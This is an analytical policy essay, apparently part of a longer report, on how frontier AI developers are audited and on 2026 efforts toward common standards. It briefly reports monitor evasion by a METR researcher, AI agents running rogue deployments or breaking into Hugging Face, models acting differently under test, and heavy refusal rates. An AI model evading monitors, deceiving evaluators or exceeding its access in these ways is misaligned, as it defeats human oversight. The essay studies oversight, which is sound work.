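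Visa responded to such cases by saying that no company had been fully compliant at the moment of its breach. This may be true, since a company can pass an audit in spring and stop installing updates by summer. But this defense of the standard weakens the certificate, because a bank that relies on it learns only after the theft that the company wasn't compliant. After a failure, an AI scheme should find out whether the developer had changed something, the auditor had missed something or the standard had left something out, and publish the answer, since each problem needs a different fix.

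### One standard or several

Aviation and card payments each adopted a single standard, while food retailers agreed to treat several as equivalent (*mutual recognition*). The choice seems to have depended on whether anyone could impose a standard. IATA could expel an airline, and the card networks could cut off a shop. No supermarket chain had that power over the others, and several had already invested in a scheme.

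Mutual recognition would help with the dispute between standards A and B in the five-developer example, because nobody would have to switch. But suppliers may choose the easiest scheme. Suppose one recognised scheme charges 10 and catches 90% of unsafe suppliers, while another charges 6 and catches 70%. If buyers treat the certificates as equal, most suppliers will choose the cheaper scheme, and the stricter one must relax its checks or lose its customers. GFSI's comparison of written requirements would not prevent this if the schemes differ mainly in how thoroughly their auditors inspect.

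A single standard creates its own pressure to be lenient. Jim Anderson, IATA's senior audit adviser, said IATA had to avoid any requirement "that a large population of the world's airlines can't meet". IATA therefore introduced most of its additions as recommendations. Any mistake in a single standard also affects everyone who uses it.

The two routes can be combined, as when the FAA kept its own guidelines for code-share audits and accepted IOSA as one way to meet them. These histories can't show which route makes products safer, because the industries differ in too many ways. For AI, mutual recognition would probably be quicker to arrange, because developers and governments have already started from different standards. Mutual recognition would be safer if each scheme also re-audited a sample of the developers that the others had approved and published any disagreements.

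### Whether AI buyers could insist

An airline that refused the common audit risked losing its partners, a food supplier its largest customer, and a shop its ability to take cards. Few AI buyers have that much power over a leading developer, whatever they now write into their contracts. Walmart can drop one of many vegetable suppliers without customers noticing, but a bank that drops one of five leading AI developers may lose the model that does its work best.

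Buyers would therefore have to act together. Suppose meeting a standard would delay a developer's next model and cost it 100 in profit, and that each of its 20 largest buyers brings in 8 in profit. If 12 of them threaten to leave, the developer should ignore them, because it stands to lose only 96. A thirteenth would raise the loss to 104, and the developer should then meet the standard. The eight retailers of 2007 show that competing buyers can reach such an agreement, though it took them years. The threat also works only if at least one good developer already holds the credential, because otherwise the buyers would have to go without frontier AI.

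A single government department can sometimes impose safety standards on its suppliers without the help of other buyers. After a charter crash killed 256 American service members and crew in 1985, Congress barred the Department of Defense from hiring airlines that did not meet the department's safety standards. The department later extended its reviews to foreign code-share partners that carried its staff, and could cancel a contract at any time. GAO notes that airlines had to comply to keep their government travel contracts. A defence ministry could make similar demands of AI developers, though it might waive them to get the most capable model. Cloud companies that resell several developers' models could also refuse to list models without a credential, but some have invested heavily in the developers they would have to refuse.

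Powerful buyers have reason to demand an audit when a supplier's failures would hurt them. An airline sells seats on its partner's flights under its own name, a supermarket has to recall contaminated food, and banks that issue cards bear much of the cost of fraud. A hospital would likewise suffer if its AI system leaked patients' records or gave dangerous advice, so it has good reason to demand an audit that covers those faults. But it would lose little business if criminals used the same model to design a weapon. If buyers decided what a shared AI credential covered, it would probably cover privacy and reliability well before the catastrophic risks that most concern governments.

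## How AI developers are audited now

Outside experts already examine the leading AI developers for some of the catastrophic risks that ordinary buyers have little reason to pay to avoid. The developers invite most of these examinations, which usually produce a report rather than a certificate. Several developers hold the same certificate, but it covers how a company manages AI, not how dangerous its models are.

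### Who checks what

OpenAI reports that it has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers. Government institutes can draw on classified knowledge of weapons, which private evaluators usually lack.

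Similar tests have continued with newer models. METR's *Updates* list pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that the British institute had received early access and that Apollo Research was among the outside assessors.

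Evaluators can test some models without the developer's cooperation. METR's *Featured Research* includes three evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models in which the companies took no part. Anyone can download those models, but testing them reveals nothing about what their developers keep in-house or how they supervise it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the nearest thing to a common audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write before answering, and shared private information about how they use and monitor AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission) but could not have hidden a large one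 from an active investigation.

METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of waiting for each new product, which suits a credential for companies. But the exercise had no pass mark, and none of the four companies received a certificate. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what METR could disclose about it.

### Reviews of a company's own risk reports

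Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models under its own safety policy, and METR has reviewed parts of several. In May 2026, METR concluded that one report's section on the automation of AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing.

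METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

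METR has criticised Anthropic, whose cooperation it needs. This is encouraging, but Anthropic chose to invite the reviews, and in Gujarat the cleaner factories probably hired the more trusted auditors.

METR has also tested the software that monitors AI agents. In early 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. That October, METR published the results of a three-week test at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. They also found new weaknesses. These two tests are about as similar as current assessments get, but they can't show which company has better monitors, because the number of weaknesses found also depends on the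 testers' skill.

### One model under three policies

Most leading developers have a safety policy that names dangerous capabilities and describes what the company will do when a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 of these policies. The table shows how three of the policies defined an important threshold for help with biological weapons as of December 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

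| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the model helps them do | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Cause extra expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios |
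| Compared with | Not stated in the definition | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| What crossing it triggers | Safeguards set for that threshold | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Mitigations for a heightened risk of severe harm |

Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a known pathogen from 2% to 10% but gives no useful help with spreading it. The model has probably crossed OpenAI's threshold, which requires only help with creating the pathogen, but probably not Anthropic's, which also requires that the novice be able to use the weapon.

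Google DeepMind's definition requires a forecast. If 50 people try, the model leads to four more successes. If each success has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that kills 10,000 people, the model adds 400 expected deaths. If the chance is 10%, it adds 4,000. Google DeepMind would then have to decide whether either number counts as severe. The same test result could therefore mean that a model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that the answer depends on how many people are likely to try.

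The comparison group matters just as much. Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time with the new model, 8% with today's ordinary chatbots, and 2% with the tools of 2021. A trial that compares the new model with today's chatbots would find an improvement of two percentage points, while one that compares it with the 2021 tools would find eight. Both trials could be accurate, but a reader who saw only the headline results might think that one model was four times as dangerous as another.

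The companies have also reported different kinds of evidence. According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with trials on novices, tasks related to acquiring pathogens and a public set of biology questions. OpenAI rated o1-preview "medium" partly because it could help experts plan known biological threats. Putting results about experts and novices on the same scale requires assumptions about how many people in each group would attempt an attack.

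The policies also differ in the dangers they list. Google DeepMind's policy covered harmful manipulation and misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developer didn't intend), but METR lists neither among the main dangers in the other two policies. A buyer therefore couldn't use audits against these policies to compare the models. A common standard would have to specify the attacker, the task, the comparison group and the kind of evidence.

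### The certificates that developers already share

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have announced certificates for some of their cloud or office products. An independent auditor issues the certificate, which normally lasts three years, and returns each year to check that the organisation's management system still works.

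This is a shared credential in form. To get it, a company must have a policy on AI, assign clear responsibilities, assess risks and effects on others, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. But the standard doesn't limit how much a model may help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Suppose one developer allows its filters to fail against up to 30% of attacks, measures a failure rate of 25% and records the result properly. Another sets a limit of 1%, measures 2% and forgets to follow up. The first could pass this part of the audit while the second would have a fault to correct, even though the second developer's filters are far better. The chemical industry's certificate had the same weakness.

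The certificate may also cover only some of a company's products, so a buyer has to check its scope. It is still useful groundwork, because an auditor who wants to know why a developer released a risky model will learn more if the company keeps records and someone is responsible for the decision. The spread of the certificate also suggests that rivals will accept a common audit when it involves little delay or disclosure of secrets, though an audit of dangerous capabilities would involve much more of both.

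AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product itself. It is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for agents. The standard covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. It requires technical tests at least every three months, which makes it harder for a company to pass on paperwork alone.

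An AIUC-1 certificate applies to a particular agent with particular filters and permissions. A bank's customer-service agent might refuse every question about weapons because the bank has restricted it to questions about accounts. The underlying model could still answer those questions in another product, or inside the developer's offices with its filters off. The certificate would therefore be a poor reason for a rival developer to trust the company that built the model, even though it would be a good reason for the bank's customers to trust the agent.

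### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies used the ordinary developer API, with some outer safety filters relaxed. Neither company inspected the other's training, unreleased models or release decisions.

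VentureBeat reports that reasoning models generally resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, and that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude in Anthropic's own tests. Because that second finding favors a competitor, it is more credible than a developer's praise for its own model. Anthropic also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes.

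The last result shows how much a ranking can depend on the scoring rule. In a hypothetical case, model A refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 27 right and 3 wrong, while model B refuses 10 and gets 54 right and 36 wrong. Model B ranks higher if the score counts correct answers, but lower if it counts only how many wrong answers a model avoids. Anthropic made a similar point in VentureBeat about tests of difficult situations, which involve so many design choices that no single research team can explore them all.

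Rival testers have little reason to be lenient, unlike auditors whom the developer pays. But rivals might exaggerate each other's faults or agree to go easy on each other, and anything they learn could help them compete. The exercise avoided much of the last problem by giving each side little more access than paying customers already had. The findings went out of date quickly because OpenAI had released GPT-5 before they appeared.

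### What checking costs

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, and notes that METR still had fewer than 50 full-time employees. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, had about 400. Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

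A recent assessment gives some idea of how much labour deep access requires. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from METR worked at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks, and held about 15 interviews. Repeating this twice a year at five developers would take 280 person-weeks, a year's work for about six people. But METR was mainly asking how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Answering ten questions on that scale would take about 60 people, more than METR's entire staff.

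Audits also take work from the developer. Anthropic said an early project with METR required significant science and engineering support from Anthropic itself. Time is also short before a release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model.

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it access to models and free computing credits. It has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The same arrangement applied after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate. METR took no payment and published its own report in August. An evaluator that relies on donors can turn down a developer's money, but it still needs the developer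 to give it access.

### Secrets and stale results

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can't narrow that range because, METR says, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

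Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument, since faster rivals are one of the dangers an audit is meant to reduce. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were needed for safety.

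METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to say whether its findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they can't tell whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. A scheme could have a second evaluator read the full file and state publicly whether it agrees with the first.

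Giving outsiders access also creates a risk of leaks. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

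Audit results can be out of date by the time they are published. METR's review of Anthropic's August report covered the models as of 15 July but appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, according to the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A credential based on the July models would have been accurate about them but might have misled a buyer who assumed it covered Anthropic's newest models.

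Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research was more optimistic about one important risk, telling NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current systems aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Even if he is right, the same claim about a later model would need new evidence.

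### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like that of employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These *embedded evaluators* could follow a model through training instead of receiving it shortly before release, which would help with short deadlines and stale results.

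Anthropic's first announced partner was Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would test safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing urgency, and Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it has commercial reasons not to upset a partner. Anthropic said that in the long term the funding should come from pooled or government sources, which would be closer to the common fund in Gujarat.

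In October, Anthropic announced that METR had begun work under broader terms. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access, with METR at the highest and SecureBio at the lowest. McCandlish says that METR's earlier 11-week assessment was separate from this arrangement. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

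| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess risks, incidents and practices | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Assess whether models could work against their developer unnoticed |
| Access | About the same as the company's risk teams, except for customer data, legal secrets and model architecture | Narrow and limited to the task | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; talks with researchers |
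| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | Needs Anthropic's approval | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Although Apollo Research and METR each have six people in these teams, their results will be hard to compare. METR can look broadly for problems at Anthropic, while Apollo Research will spend four months on four specific claims at OpenAI. One of these claims is that training did not give the model a reason to subvert its developer's intentions. If METR reports three problems and Apollo Research reports one, the difference could come from the companies, the questions they asked or the access they had.

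Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because evaluators get only the resources each assessment needs. That seems a fair reading of the promise, but broader access doesn't always make a better credential. Apollo Research's four claims are narrow enough for another team to check at another company, whereas a general search for problems is harder to repeat.

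Goodfire's role is less like an audit. It will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz compares the role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator hoping for such an offer would have a strong reason to please the developer, even if it charged nothing for its assessments.

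METR now has agreements with both companies. For OpenAI, it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and it can set its own priorities within agreed limits. If METR asked the same questions at both companies and published the answers in the same form, it could produce a comparison that neither company's own policy allows, but it would first need similar access and publication rights at both.

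### The dismissals at OpenAI

The move to embed evaluators soon led to a dispute over what employees may tell them. CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three employees. The company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders.

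OpenAI disputed this characterisation. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors, collaboration with independent safety organisations remained core to its safety work, and it was finalising contracts. The November agreements support the claim about contracts but do not show why the employees lost their jobs.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might break a real confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something relevant to safety. Without knowing what the employees shared and what the rules allowed, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was protecting its secrets or punishing candour. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators.

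Staff often know about problems that don't appear in test results. In October, METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an engineer reports that managers ignored a warning before a release. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and no document records it, the public may learn only that Apollo Research couldn't answer a question.

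## Attempts in 2026 to agree on a common standard

In 2026 several groups tried to agree on rules that would make audits of different AI developers comparable. The most ambitious attempt came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

These companies feared accidents, but they also had a commercial reason to want common rules. They could not plan for a government order issued after a launch, as they could for a published test, even a strict one. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

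### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan titled *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July. The plan suggests that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

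The new body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would hand over these models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety limits. They would update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter. They would consult developers about the tests at first, but later write their own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train models to pass them.

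The 30 days in Hassabis's plan include about 21 working days. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more, and SecureBio had about a fifth as many with Astra. But 30 days is the plan's upper limit, so a developer that handed over its model a week before launch might also comply.

The review would be voluntary at first. Once the tests were shown to work, the United States could require every frontier model to pass them before release there, which would turn something close to a shared credential into a licence. Hassabis expects the "frontier" label to attract volunteers and called it "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have", according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. But a developer would earn this label by building a powerful model, whether or not it was safe, so buyers would need a separate statement that the model had passed the tests.

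The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the dangers grew, a power that Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) put at the top of its report. This could make a credential harder to agree on, because a company might accept a common audit but not want its rivals to have any say in how fast it works.

A month earlier, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had proposed checks on companies rather than on models. Once a year, an auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own published safety policy. Audits against common technical standards would come later. Auditors would work from a fixed set of documents, such as model cards (summaries of what a model can do and how its developer tested it). Developers could respond to the findings and plan fixes before the report became final and went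 confidentially to the regulator.

Google's limits on access would protect secrets, but they might leave the auditor with less access than AAL-1, which includes querying the model itself. Buyers wouldn't see the report, so they would depend on the regulator to publish a verdict.

Hassabis's plan quickly won support from other technology executives. TechCentral reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk all responded favourably, and Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, adds Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of the payments company Block. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Still, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agreed on the need for outside tests before release and an American-led system that could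 certify compliance and limit access to models judged too dangerous.

### From a federal body to a private one

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy treated the creation of a regulator as imminent. Thomas writes that under the proposal, the regulator would have reported to the SEC.

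But the effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to a report cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn summarizes the same report more fully in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). That article attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use to train AI. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

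The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began talks before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

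All three companies had publicly asked for something stronger. OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argued that the world needs more than voluntary commitments and individual company policies. Google wanted binding rules that a government agency could veto, and Amodei wanted the agency itself to have the power. This is some evidence against the suspicion that they set out to avoid regulation, though a company risks little by supporting a law that may never pass.

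### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies' tentative name for the body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, the plan was for it to:

- support outside tests of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- decide which audit firms and individual auditors are qualified;
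- set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation.

The power to qualify auditors would make the authority an accreditor. It could refuse auditors who sell advice to the companies they audit, or require auditors to let someone else repeat part of their work. It could also approve almost any firm that applied. The published accounts don't list what an auditor would have to prove, so it isn't yet clear whether the authority would prevent auditor shopping or only give lenient auditors official approval.

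The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some members of the group doubted, with good reason, that it had enough resources. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the Center's budget at $10 million a year, and reports that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. METR alone raised commitments of about seven times that budget in six months. A private authority could afford more tests, but if it also decided which other organisations may test models, it would be accrediting its own competitors.

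Membership was also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models (those that anyone can download) were unlikely to face evaluation in the first round, although the standards could apply to them later. Their absence could affect whether the founders stayed. In the five-developer example with *g* = 0.5, founders had reason to leave if there were three of them, but not if there were four. If competition between the real companies is similar, the authority would need a fourth major developer early on.

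Stan notes that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. Thomas writes that bodies like FINRA have mandatory membership, industry funding, and a government agency that can direct or overrule them. Without government involvement, the authority would have no such agency and no legal power to make developers join. The airline association IATA had no such power either, but airlines that failed its audit risked losing partners. A developer that left would lose little unless buyers, insurers or governments had begun to ask for the authority's approval.

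The choice of leaders could also affect trust in the authority. 李 lists former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and former White House advisers Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar among the people under discussion for senior roles. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR. The group had not yet contacted everyone on the list. If Barnes took such a role while still running METR, she would have to stay out of the authority's decision on whether METR is qualified to audit.

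One report that the authority formally launched in October is unconfirmed. As of early December, it is therefore best to treat the authority as a plan and to assume that its founders have not yet produced its standards or list of qualified auditors.

### How the Frontier Model Forum differs

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. It identifies good safety practices, supports the development of standards, promotes research, and helps companies share information with governments and others, and it can do all of this without having to decide that a member has failed.

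The planned authority would have to make such decisions, or at least choose the auditors who make them. The authority and the Forum could work together. For example, the Forum might publish a method for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and the authority could set a pass mark and require auditors to use the method. Google similarly suggested in its June paper that a regulator could draw on the Forum's guidelines.

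But the Forum's record doesn't show that its members would accept bad results from a common auditor, since companies can share methods and still refuse to be judged by them. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The authority could answer this criticism by publishing the results the first time a company fails an audit.

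### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although Trump called it "morally binding" (iDNES.cz, 2026, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

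The companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed on dates for several of the commitments. The table combines a summary of the clauses from Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) with the dates in the White House statement, as reported by CNA (2026).

| Clause | What each company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from gaining access to systems they shouldn't | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
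| Internal team | Make sure the controls work, and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent auditor assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the team and auditor and receive their reports | Aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |
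| Common standards | "Meet regularly to establish standards" with the other signatories | None announced |

The clause on external auditors is an advance for any signatory that had no outside auditor. The board committee could also help, because the auditor would report to directors who don't run the company from day to day. Each company has some assurance that its rivals will hire auditors too, because all six face the same public deadline and anyone can check in January whether they met it.

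Even if all six companies meet the deadline, they will not hold a shared credential, because each auditor would assess one company's controls. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the clauses contain no pass mark, no rule on who is qualified to audit and no duty to publish the result. Each company also seems free to choose and pay its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

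The dates are also a problem. A company may hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will check. If it hires the auditor on 31 December and its board committee meets on 31 January, the auditor will have had one month, and even an AAL-1 audit can take up to a few months. The committee may therefore hear little more than what the auditor plans to do.

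The clause about common standards could change this. If the six companies agreed on the same minimum controls, tests and form of public statement, their auditors could issue a shared credential. But the December announcement refers only to "minimum internal standards" and doesn't make clear whether all six would share them. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

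### The Paris call

In November, six countries and ten AI companies endorsed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit reports that the countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and that the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The companies promised to allow some independent tests of their models, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The signatories also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. That promise goes further toward a shared credential than any of the Accord's clauses that have deadlines, but BetaKit says it isn't clear how anyone would enforce it.

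Several developers have now made overlapping promises to different groups:

| Company | Standards Authority | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Founder | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Probably outside the first round | Signed | Did not sign |
| Cohere | No reported role | Did not sign | Signed |
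| Mistral | No reported role | Did not sign | Signed |

Anthropic and OpenAI could end up helping to write three sets of standards. If these differ, each company may have to go through several audits of the same safeguards, as airlines and food suppliers did before they had common audits. The groups writing the standards could avoid this by using the same tests and recognising one another's auditors. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) might be able to help. In October, AISI offered in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to work with developers on shared practices that could later inform formal standards, and said it wasn't trying to impose requirements.

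### The case made by Meta and Nvidia

Companies that oppose new regulation have an argument worth considering. Huang said that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). If he is right, an audit designed around catastrophes would delay useful products and protect people from very little.

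This argument is more about what a standard should cover than whether to have one. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems in July, and a standard for keeping agents under control would be useful even if nobody built a model that could threaten humanity. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose anything that might slow developers down, because it earns more when they buy more chips.

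Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord, including its clause on external auditors. They evidently accept some outside checks, at least when each company controls its own. The remaining obstacles to a common standard concern its cost, whom the parties trust, and who would write it.

### Cost

Hassabis expects the standards body to need substantial funds, mostly from the industry, to pay for experts and computing power. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. A body with 100 such engineers would spend about $100 million a year on their pay, about as much as the nuclear industry's inspection body spent in total in 2010. The Commerce Department's centre could employ ten of them if it spent its whole budget on their pay.

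The leading developers could afford this, but a smaller one might not. If five companies split the $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, which is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion and 20% for one with revenue of $100 million. 李 reports that some people in the industry worry that the authority would become a barrier to entry. Equal fees are one way that could happen.

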